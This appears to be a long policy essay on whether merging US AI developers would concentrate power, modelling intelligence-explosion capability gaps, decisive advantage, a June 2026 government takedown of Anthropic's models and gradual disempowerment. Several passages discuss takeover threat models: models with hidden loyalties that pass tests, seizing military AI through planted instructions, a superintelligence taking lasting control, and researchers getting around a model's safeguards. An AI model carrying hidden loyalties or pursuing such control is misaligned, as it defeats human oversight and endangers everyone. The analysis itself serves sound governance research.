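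If a follower is three months behind the leader on the same path, the gap between them is exactly what the leader has gained in the last three months. In about 40% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of progress fit into four months, which is nine times the normal pace. If that pace were constant over the four months, a follower three months behind would be at a disadvantage of about 180 times. So a gap of two orders of magnitude is more likely in their model than the one-in-five chance of ten years of progress in one year suggests, provided that the follower does not catch up by other means.

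Even without further acceleration, the initial jump would widen the gap. Software accounts for about half of progress, so software progress at eight times its old speed equals four times the normal overall pace. A three-month lead would then mean a tenfold gap. r matters mostly because it affects how long the gap keeps widening. If Erdil and Barnett are right that the explosion ends within one order of magnitude, it could put the follower at most about ten times further behind.

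### The gap closes when the leader slows down

Since the gap equals the leader's most recent three months of progress, it shrinks when progress slows. Suppose the leader automates AI research, improves at ten times the normal pace for a year, and then reaches a ceiling ten orders of magnitude up. The follower does the same three months later:

| Months after the leader automates AI research | Leader's advantage |
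|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times |
| 3 to 12 | 316 times |
| 13 | 46 times |
| 14 | 6.8 times |
| 15 | None |

The leader keeps its full advantage for nine months, then loses it over about three more. If the ceiling were only three orders of magnitude away, the leader would reach it in a little over three and a half months, and the full advantage would last less than three weeks. In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress tapers off, so the gap would still close, but more gradually.

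A leader in this position therefore has limited time to win decisive power. A higher ceiling gives it more time, while faster progress gives it a larger advantage but also brings it to the ceiling sooner. The most dangerous case is very rapid progress with a very high ceiling.

These calculations assume that the two developers have equal computing power and face the same limit on software progress. With twice as many chips, the leader would keep a twofold advantage in effective compute even after both had reached that limit. It would probably also progress faster before then, so its lead in months would grow. The leader might also find a new way to improve its AI before the follower caught up, most likely through chips.

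### Three types of intelligence explosion

AI could improve AI through better software, better chip designs, or robots that build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach software research first and chip production last, with each new feedback loop adding to those already running. This gives three types of intelligence explosion, which differ in speed and in who controls them. The figures in the table are Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates.

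| | Software | AI-technology | Full-stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI improves** | Software alone | Software and chip technology | Software, chip technology and chip production |
| **Main delay** | Training models, about three months | Producing new chips, many months | Building factories, years |
| **Who controls it** | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also owners of mines, construction and energy, including in China and the Gulf states |
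| **Chance that progress accelerates** | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Room for growth in effective compute** | 12 orders of magnitude | 18 orders of magnitude | 23 orders of magnitude |

The software explosion is both the fastest and the one that concentrates power the most, because it needs very little from anyone else. A company with a large stock of chips can write a better training method and start using it without waiting for a supplier, so no supplier can refuse, raise the price or demand a share of the results. A full-stack explosion needs the cooperation of thousands of firms in many countries, which takes time and gives each of them some bargaining power.

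Even in a software explosion, the leader still depends somewhat on others. Its data centres need electricity, it may rent its chips from another company, and it is subject to the police and courts of the country where it has its offices. Davidson and colleagues say only that power "could" end up in one country or company, if the explosion is large enough for the front-runner to pull very far ahead. They also think a software explosion is the type least likely to accelerate.

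How long the leader keeps its advantage depends partly on how soon hardware progress follows the software explosion. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which the software explosion stalls after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress must wait for better chips and new factories. The follower would have plenty of time to catch up in software. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more and helps shorten the delays in making chips, so the next feedback loop starts before the software explosion has noticeably slowed. A leader that had secured its chip supply by then might never give the follower a chance to catch up.

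Many arguments about fast takeoff implicitly assume the rapid scenario. In the bumpy scenario, progress may be just as fast for a few months, but the leader's advantage is smaller and soon disappears.

### From a capability gap to power over others

A decisive strategic advantage requires superiority over everyone, including governments with armies, and not just over the next developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how a lead in AI supposedly produces that advantage. AGI would automate most work, which would speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority would become military superiority. They doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination. Each of these steps also takes time, and rivals may catch up before the leader completes them.

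Paul Christiano raised a related objection in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary in 2014. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better technique still does less research than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

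AI budgets have grown enormously since then. By the same reckoning, a company spending $100 billion a year would need about a hundredfold rise. This is smaller than the 316-fold gap in the example, but that gap is in effective compute, which is an input to making AI. A hundred times more effective compute does not produce a hundred times more goods.

One commenter replied to Christiano that a project could gain a decisive advantage without outproducing the world, by overpowering a few important armies or stealing what others produce. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

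#### What the leader could do in time

The plausible routes to power within a few months need little construction. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, and that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how someone might seize the AI systems that run a military, through cyberattack, political subversion or hidden instructions planted by insiders. This would be quicker than building an army, but it would work only if militaries had already handed a lot of control to AI.

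New weapons would take longer. Superhuman AI could design them quickly, but Chan and colleagues point out that it would still have to run physical experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with any regulations. If a weapon takes two years to develop and manufacture, the follower in the example above would have equally good software nine months before the weapon is ready, and the leader would have only a three-month head start in building it.

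The most valuable use of a short lead is to stop the follower from catching up. The leader might sabotage its rival's data centres, buy up the chips it needs, or persuade a government to shut it down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the leader could secure rare minerals, chipmaking materials and good sites for power generation before others saw their value. These purchases require money and lawyers more than factories. They also leave a public record, and a government could block or reverse them while it still had the power to do so.

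Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, he expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. The claim about nuclear deterrents is the hardest to accept within a short window. To disarm a nuclear power, the leader would have to find and disable nearly all its weapons, including those on submarines, without being able to rehearse the attack. A company or government could therefore become far stronger than any rival and still be unable to force a nuclear state to obey.

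#### How others might respond

Rivals could act before the leader does. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, if the United States started clearly pulling away, China might use force while it could still stop the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this to an old idea in international relations, that uneven growth and the fear of being overtaken can cause war. Even if a decisive advantage isn't actually available, a rival that believes it is has the same reason to attack.

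A company also has to deal with its own government. Bostrom expected powerful states that foresaw an intelligence explosion to monitor the leading projects or take control of them. If the government noticed in time, the advantage would pass to officials and still be in few hands. A company that wanted to keep the advantage would have to conceal its progress from the state, its own staff and anyone using its models. Concealment is easier if the explosion takes four months than if it takes two years.

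Finally, the leader has to be willing to use its advantage. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares superintelligence with the American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War. The United States knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack first, but the government let the monopoly lapse. Commenters on KatjaGrace's summary disagree about whether an attack would have succeeded, since the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and industry. One suggests that a country with even odds of dominating the world or being destroyed would probably decline the gamble, while an AI indifferent to risk might take it.

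Alexander notes that superintelligence might offer a bloodless way to change a regime, which would make the advantage more tempting to use than a nuclear bomb. But the American example suggests that people may hesitate until the chance has gone. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to take lasting control. If so, the fact that an advantage is short-lived protects better against ambitious people than against misaligned AI.

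## What a merger still changes in a fast takeoff

Suppose that one developer would win decisive power in a fast takeoff whether or not the government merged the industry. A merger could still change who runs the winning project, whether anyone can stop them before they become too strong, and how many of them have to agree before the project acts. These things matter even if the merger doesn't change the project's lead over everyone else.

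Power would be much more concentrated if a chief executive alone commanded a company's AI than if a board of twelve officials had to vote on its use, even if both had the same decisive advantage. A merger might replace the chief executive with such a board. It might also replace a company that its government can restrain with a government project that nobody in the country can restrain.

### A company has to get past its own government

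*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without planning to. If alignment is possible, somebody has to decide what the AGI should value and whom it should obey. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, so the board controls the AGI and, by default, whatever the AGI builds. A large enough intelligence explosion then gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others check it quickly. The project could still give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

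MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far. Its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take control or threaten to once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful. A government-led project does not face this obstacle, but other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts needed for chipmaking until it gave them access to the weights.

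This is a serious problem for the claim that a merger adds little. If the state would probably stop a company from dominating, then even without a merger, power is less likely to end up in a few hands than the fast-takeoff argument assumes. A merger under state control would turn the company's strongest outside check into its owner. Courts, legislators and voters could still object, but they would have to restrain the government and the AI project together. In their earlier Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power, and say they have not seen a plan that seems nearly robust enough.

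Foreign countries also have limited power to check the project. A software intelligence explosion runs on chips the project already has, so withholding chipmaking parts would do little for the first several months. That leaves threatening war, which is dangerous and may not be credible.

However, MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that the prospect of a world government makes a government-led project more desirable. A company may be the least likely to become a world government, but they think it would be a bad one because corporate governance wasn't designed to control political power. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them. Even if shareholders kept control, they would probably be a small fraction of society. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect the government to intervene in a private project anyway, hastily and without involving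 other countries.

They hold these views weakly and do not argue that a government-led project is better overall. Their two claims about companies support opposite conclusions, and which one matters more depends on how often the state would step in soon enough. If it almost never would, a merger might reduce the concentration of power by replacing an unaccountable executive with officials who answer to someone. If it usually would, much depends on what officials do with a company they have seized. They could break up its lead and leave, or they could keep its AI for themselves, which would only move the power to other people instead of checking it.

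### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restrained Anthropic, a leading AI company that was far from having a decisive advantage. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and given a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government learned of their report. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

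On 12 June the US government moved from requests to demands. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at the company who described a 1 p.m. call giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call. The Commerce Department, which had issued the order, lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

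The government also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). So the government could act quickly against more than one leading developer without owning or merging them.

The shutdown also left the government with alternatives, since OpenAI's models and Anthropic's older ones stayed available throughout. If the country had only one frontier developer, shutting down its best model might leave the government without anything comparable, so officials would have more reason to hesitate.

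The episode is weaker evidence about a fast takeoff. Officials acted on a report from another company, which could test Fable only because Anthropic had released it. If a developer kept its best models for its own research, outsiders couldn't test them. The order also worked because Anthropic obeyed it, and a company close to decisive power might decide it no longer had to.

More important, restricting a release does not stop research. Mowshowitz argues in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that OpenAI would keep developing its next model on the same schedule. The order to Anthropic barred its foreign staff from using its models, but American employees could still use them to build better ones. Those controls lasted 18 days. At ten times the normal pace, a company would make about six months of ordinary progress in that time, while the public had access only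 to older models. Blocking releases during an intelligence explosion could therefore widen the gap that makes the leader dangerous. To restrain the leading company, the state would have to control how that company uses its chips.

#### Who restrains the state

Very few people had to agree to the June order. A Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says the government did not publish the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its legal basis novel. The department had previously advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such access.

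Danger may not have been the government's only motive. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary and says the government's motive is hard to judge because of its poor relationship with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon had done so illegally, to punish Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but a Pentagon official said the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

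The court took about six months to rule. At ten times the normal pace, those six months would bring five years' worth of progress. The executive can restrain a company within hours, but the courts may take months to check the executive's own actions. This supports MacAskill and Hadshar's claim that a company would struggle to take over against its government's wishes, but it does much less to ease worries about the government itself.

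It also shows that a merger would remove a company's ability to resist the government. Because Anthropic was a separate organisation with its own money and lawyers, it could refuse a request, criticise the government in public and win in court. The managers of a state project would work for the government, so they could resign or leak information, but they could not withhold the technology from it.

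### Sharing control among several countries

A merger could restore some of these checks if several governments ran the project together. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies, in which the other members could resist if one became more authoritarian. The members would have to check each other, because outsiders would find a coalition harder to restrain than a single country. A coalition would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries.

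They illustrate this with a very simple model. Suppose that at any time there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democratic country has authoritarian impulses. If n leaders would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, and their impulses are independent, then:

**chance of autocracy = 0.2^n**

With one leader the chance is 20%, with two it is 4%, and with four it is 0.16%.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that each member's leaders would turn authoritarian independently, but the same crisis or political movement might affect every member at once. If there were a 10% chance of an event that turned all the leaders authoritarian, the risk would stay above 10% however many countries joined. Also, n is the number of countries whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs, which may be smaller than the number of members. If all the project's data centres were in the United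 States, the American government might be able to seize them and ignore its partners' votes, so n would be one. Keeping essential chips, or part of the authority to operate the models, in several countries would protect a coalition more than a voting rule alone.

MacAskill and Hadshar also compare how many people each arrangement represents. Going from one person in charge to a government that represents a hundred million people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only about one more. They use this to argue that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including every country. Counting in orders of magnitude is debatable, since it treats the seven billion or so people left out as a small remainder. But the comparison shows why "a few people would have power anyway" is too crude a description, since two projects with equal power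 over the world could differ greatly in how many people have a say in using it.

An international coalition would have to exist before takeoff began, because governments could hardly negotiate one in a few months while one of them was pulling ahead. So a merger that brings in other countries early might concentrate power less than leaving a company alone until its own government seizes it. A purely American merger lacks this advantage.

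### Three ways to prevent a decisive advantage

The case for merging also assumes that, if the companies stay separate, nobody stops the leader from getting too far ahead. The three countermeasures in Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note (outside oversight, cheap access and compulsory sales of weights) would all have to work fast enough to keep up with the takeoff.

Oversight is the most basic, because a government cannot enforce the other two without knowing what the leader has built. Davidson and Hadshar want oversight to prevent the project from seeking influence illegitimately, so inspectors would need to see the models a company uses internally. After the June episode, Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards before broad release, along with staff to help test them. That is useful, but testing tied to a release could miss an intelligence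 explosion that happened entirely inside the company. Inspectors would also need AI good enough to check the leader's work, and during a takeoff the best AI for the job might be the leader's own.

Cheap access would stop the leader from hoarding its capabilities or charging monopoly prices. Other companies could use nearly the same AI as the leader to improve their products, find flaws in their computer systems and examine what the leader was doing. Serving these customers would also slow the leader slightly by diverting some of its chips from research. But the leader could cut them off at any time, and it would gain most from doing so when it was ready to seize power.

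The government may not want wide access either. In June it took the strongest available model away from almost everyone outside the company, the opposite of what this rule would require. The two policies are compatible only if officials can separate dangerous uses from the rest, for instance by giving trusted defenders the full model and the public a safer version. They moved in that direction on 26 June, when a second letter let selected partners use Mythos again, as Mayer Brown notes.

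#### Selling a model one step behind

The third rule would let competitors buy the weights of models a factor of ten behind the leader's best. The seller cannot easily take back weights, as it can access over the internet. The buyer could use the model for AI research straight away, although it would not learn the methods the leader used to train it.

A factor of ten takes about a year at the normal pace of progress and about five weeks at ten times that pace. The table shows how the rule would affect a follower that starts three months behind, if sales were instant.

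| Pace of progress | Age of a model ten times behind the best | Gap without the rule | Gap with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Three times normal | 4 months | 5.6 times | 5.6 times |
| Ten times normal | About 5 weeks | 316 times | 10 times |

The rule does nothing at the normal pace, because the follower already has a better model than the one for sale. It starts to matter only above four times the normal pace, when a three-month lead exceeds a factor of ten. This is an advantage over a rule that made the leader sell every model after a year, which would be useless in a fast takeoff because at ten times the normal pace a year-old model would be behind by a factor of ten billion.

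But delays would quickly widen the gap. If progress ran at ten times the normal pace and each sale took a month, the leader would improve almost sevenfold in the meantime, and the real gap would be about 68 times. If a sale took more than eight weeks, the follower would have built an equally good model by itself and the purchase would be worthless. A government could not negotiate prices, test each model for safety and hear appeals that quickly unless it had settled nearly everything in advance. The US government had trouble with much simpler rules in 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework for testing new models, which President Trump had called for in June, was still unpublished in mid-October.

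Effective compute is also hard for an outsider to measure. Inspectors can count chips, but in a software explosion nearly all the gains come from better software, and only the company knows how much better its latest methods are. It could understate its progress, or train two models a hundredfold apart in effective compute with nothing in between and offer the weaker one as the best model the rule required it to sell.

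The rule also creates a risk, because each sale gives another organisation a powerful model that it could misuse or let thieves copy. A tenfold limit that is safe when the leader's best model can program well may be dangerous once that model can design weapons.

Such a rule could work in a fast takeoff if the law, the price and a secure method of transfer were ready beforehand and the sales happened automatically. It would probably fail if legislators began writing it once AI research had accelerated. But the same deadline applies to a merger. Advocates of a merger cannot assume both that the government would be too slow to impose rules on the companies and that it would combine them all in time. They could reasonably answer that a merger might need only a single emergency order, while the rules need continuous technical work. Even so, a government that can take over several companies before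 takeoff could put inspectors in them instead.

The invented figures used earlier for a fast takeoff show how much this matters. In that example, a few people had a 25% chance of seizing power without a merger and a 28% chance with one, while the merger cut the risk of losing control to AI by 8 points. Even modestly effective rules could reverse the result, because if they reduced the 25% to below 20%, the merger would add more than 8 points to the chance of a few people seizing power. A merger would also make the third rule pointless within the country, because there would be no competing developer to buy the weights.

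### What happens to the people in charge

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has written a deliberately one-sided account of the dangers of a single project developing advanced AI first. He compares such a project to forging the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts those who use it. He accepts that such a project may be inevitable, or even the best option available, but wants anyone who chooses it to recognise what is wrong with it.

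He is partly concerned about legitimacy. When a project gains enough power to take over the world, it abruptly disempowers everyone else. Even if it treats them well, they live at its mercy. Citizens could in principle approve of the project, but he thinks their consent would be hard to get early in a fast takeoff.

He also worries about what power does to people. Most people want some good things and some selfish ones, and society helps keep them decent by rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad. Someone with enough power escapes those rewards and punishments. Subordinates stop bringing bad news, and keeping control starts to look prudent because it leaves every option open. An organisation that expects to become very powerful may also attract people who want power for its own sake.

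These dangers apply to any single winner, including a company that wins without a merger, but a merger could make them arise sooner. Until it wins, a leading private company needs customers and investors, and it has to worry about competitors and regulators. A merged project has no domestic competitors from the first day and may also have the state's protection. A merger also makes it clear in advance which organisation will matter most, which gives ambitious people time to get into it. A merged project could therefore have quite different people in charge from a private company that reaches the same level of power.

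Cotton-Barratt thinks having even a few projects would greatly reduce the problem, because they could punish one another's misconduct and would have to compete for customers, although they might collude. In a fast takeoff, these pressures might last only until one project pulled ahead, but they would still affect who was running that project when it did.

### When a merger leaves more power with China

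In the reverse case from the footnote to Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note, a merger reduces concentration by slowing the United States enough for China to keep a lot of power. The delay could come from bureaucracy, less innovation, or Chinese attempts to obstruct the project, such as a blockade of Taiwan. This delay would have to outweigh the benefit of pooling all the Western developers' chips.

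To keep either country from gaining a decisive advantage, a merger would have to delay the US by about the right number of months. Mowshowitz agrees with an estimate that the US is roughly nine months ahead. If China followed the same path nine months later, and both countries progressed at ten times the normal pace for long enough, the US would have an advantage of about 32 million times in effective compute. A merger that delayed the US by six months would reduce this to 316 times, and a nine-month delay would eliminate it. A ten-month delay would put China almost seven times ahead, and might give it the decisive advantage. China has fewer chips, which would leave the US somewhat more room for error, but nobody could plan the delay from a merger that precisely.

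Such a merger would also spread power between countries but not within them. Two governments would be able to resist each other, but each would have a single AI project and face no comparable force at home. An American citizen might have less influence over the government than before the merger, even if the merger had kept one country from dominating the world. A government that wanted to leave China some power could instead slow its own developers directly, without giving one project control over all of them.

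## How a merger concentrates power in a slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, a lead of a few months produces only a small capability gap, so several developers could have similar capabilities for years. A policy of merging them would end that parity. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar argue that this would concentrate power by removing competing projects, reducing everyone else's access to advanced AI, and tying the remaining project more closely to the US government.

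### Removing competitors

The merged project would have more chips, staff and money than any of the companies it replaced. It would also have no domestic competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Davidson and Hadshar add that competition gives each developer a reason to show that its models serve the public and are not biased towards the company.

A model with a secret loyalty behaves normally in tests but works for a particular person or small group. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably build in such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to discover it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a chief executive who has the company's AI build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors. If the company later supplies the government and the army,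 the executive could use those systems to seize power or have them ignore certain orders.

More time might not solve the problem. Hadshar notes that if one supplier is far ahead, only its own models are capable enough to inspect its models, and they may have the same loyalty. In a slow takeoff without a merger, the army could use one company's model to inspect another's.

A merger could take that option away within a few years. If nobody outside the project may train a better model, and the project keeps improving at the recent rate of about ten times a year in effective compute, it would be 316 times ahead of the best outside model after two and a half years. A three-month lead produces the same gap when progress runs at ten times its normal pace. If outsiders kept up with software improvements, which account for about half of progress, and lacked only the additional chips, the gap would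 take about five years to get that wide. So a merger in a slow takeoff could eventually leave domestic outsiders as far behind as a very fast takeoff would. Chinese developers might keep up, but the Pentagon would be very unlikely to use a Chinese model to inspect its weapons.

Competitors are an imperfect check because they can usually test only the models that a company releases. They would miss a loyalty that existed only in the version the company sold to the army.

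### Reducing access to advanced AI

Competing companies have a strong reason to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would not have this incentive, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the rest of the world to get less access. The future systems they have in mind would let people shape their lives far more than they can today, so the loss would grow as AI improved. After several years, a newspaper or an opposition party might be using much weaker AI than the government it was trying to scrutinise.

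Even without a merger, however, access to frontier AI would be limited. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of private companies are already starting to decide who can work at the frontier, in the name of safety. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. If he is right, a merger would reduce access less than it first appears to. But while the companies remain separate, a customer refused by one can try another, unless they all refuse for the same reason, such as a government order.

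If a merged project let other companies adapt and sell its models, customers would have a choice of products, and prices would probably stay low. But all the products would come from the same underlying model, so they could share its biases.

Even two suppliers of AI advisers may be too few. In the Apex scenario from 80,000 Hours, the president proposes to stop Apex from merging with another AI company, Paradox. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the proposal. Most of the advisers are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest.

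### Tying the project to the government

Davidson and Hadshar expect AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are. But officials have limited time, and there is only one president, so the government would be more closely involved with a single project than with each of several. The single project would gain resources besides AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

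During a slow takeoff, government agencies would probably replace many of their staff with AI. Hadshar imagines a head of state who has these systems trained to obey the head of state personally and later cancels an election. By then, AI has replaced some of the officials who would have objected. If one project trained every model the government used, the head of state would need the cooperation of only one set of managers. If several companies trained the models, any of them could refuse or make the request public.

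Competition among developers is an incomplete protection, because a president could give all the contracts to whichever company was most willing to cooperate. It helps most if the law also requires the government to buy from more than one developer.

Armies tend to buy new technology slowly. Hadshar fears that AI procurement will stay slow for years and then suddenly speed up under pressure from a rival country, before armies have learned how to vet AI properly.

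### Why competition lasts better than written safeguards

The law could limit a merged project. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making its capabilities and risk analyses more transparent and restricting its right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. But a government could abandon any of these rules more easily than a developer could escape competition.

A company that keeps its best model from its customers loses some of them, and money, even if no official notices, whereas a merged project that breaks a rule suffers only if somebody enforces the rule. The enforcer may be the part of government that benefits from the breach. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that power-seeking people in authority might remove protections that had become inconvenient.

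A slow takeoff gives the safeguards on a merged developer more opportunities to fail. If there were a 5% chance each year that a government abandoned an essential safeguard, the chance over ten years would be about 40%. But governments could also use those ten years to strengthen the rules. Keeping the developers separate may not prevent power from concentrating either, since they may collude or one may gradually outgrow the others.

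Hadshar's notes on power concentration suggest another weakness in written safeguards. She divides the checks on power into formal ones such as laws and elections, hard ones such as money and military force, and soft ones such as access to information. She worries much more about the formal checks when hard power and the ability to understand events are already concentrated. A merger would rely on written safeguards, which are formal checks, while weakening the hard and soft ones.

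### How institutions could stop needing people

People could also lose influence in a slow takeoff without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. It is also because these institutions need human labour and thought to function, so they do badly if they neglect people too much. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen the world without it.

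AI that could do nearly all human work would remove the need for human workers. It would also make it harder for people to exert influence deliberately. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%, so people provide most of the work and most of the demand. If AI took over the work, most people would lose their main income. Without major redistribution, businesses would then have less reason to make what people want. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its competitors and might have to give up the practice or close. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make the switch to AI more necessary.

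Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the other, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

A state relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices, and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI produced most of the revenue and did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

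Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their people. In her interview, Hadshar estimates that oil provides roughly 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or perhaps because it still needs its other taxpayers. If the second explanation is correct, even Norway's democracy might struggle once nearly all the country's revenue came from AI.

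Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can write and pass on ideas itself, which would remove this limit. Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early and fairly harmless example. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Even other companies' models would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

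Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions could make each other worse as easily as they could correct each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Fixing the problem in one institution can also move it to another. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people could buy things again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

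### What a merger does to gradual disempowerment

Competition drives much of this process, but it is mostly competition among the firms and states that use AI. Merging the American developers would leave that competition in place. Two insurers that bought their AI from the same merged project would still have to cut staff to keep up with each other, and the American and Chinese governments would still have military reasons to automate.

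A sole supplier could limit how its customers use AI, though. It could refuse to supply AI for deciding court cases, or build a requirement for human approval into every product. A company with competitors could not keep such limits for long, because its customers would switch to another supplier. This is probably the best argument for a merger as a defence against gradual disempowerment. But a government could impose the same limits on several developers by law, so a merger would mainly make the limits easier to enforce.

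Kulveit and colleagues also expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Countries that accept the cost may also fall behind those that don't, and a merger within one country does not reduce that risk.

A merged project may not want to restrain its customers. If the state owned it, the income from AI would go straight to the treasury, and officials would gain revenue whenever an employer replaced workers with the project's systems. The government would become a rentier state more directly than if it taxed several private companies.

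A merger would also reduce some of the bargaining power people still had. Businesses and local governments could no longer threaten to buy their AI elsewhere. AI researchers, who might be among the last people with valuable skills, would have only one frontier employer in the country. An engineer who objects to what a company is doing can now leave for a competitor, but after a merger, resigning could mean giving up frontier research. Most other workers would still have many possible employers, so the direct effect on their wages would be small.

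People may still need some central control to be safe. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz knows of no good solution to gradual disempowerment, and thinks the problem is especially hard for anyone who rejects all collective ways of steering the future. But laws and treaties are collective ways of steering it, and they do not require a single developer.

### Would everyone lose power?

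Davidson doubts that the process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions of their scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

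Davidson's economic argument is that people would still own capital after wages disappeared. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would also keep some control over culture, because they would decide what to pay for. Most people own little capital, so wealth would still likely become highly concentrated. But Davidson cannot see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would lose control as well. If alignment were solved, these leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

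Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A co-author added that a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, because they can't fall back on wages as a worker who loses their savings can. Kulveit also questioned whether the people formally in charge would keep actual control. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, if AI systems served the American state, its leaders might end up approving decisions they no longer made. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

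Davidson asked why leaders would not notice this and change the AI's goals. Another commenter objected that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion and revolution, which looks more like an AI takeover than a gradual drift. The objection is fair, but the commenter also thought that persuasive writers played a part, and AI could write persuasively too.

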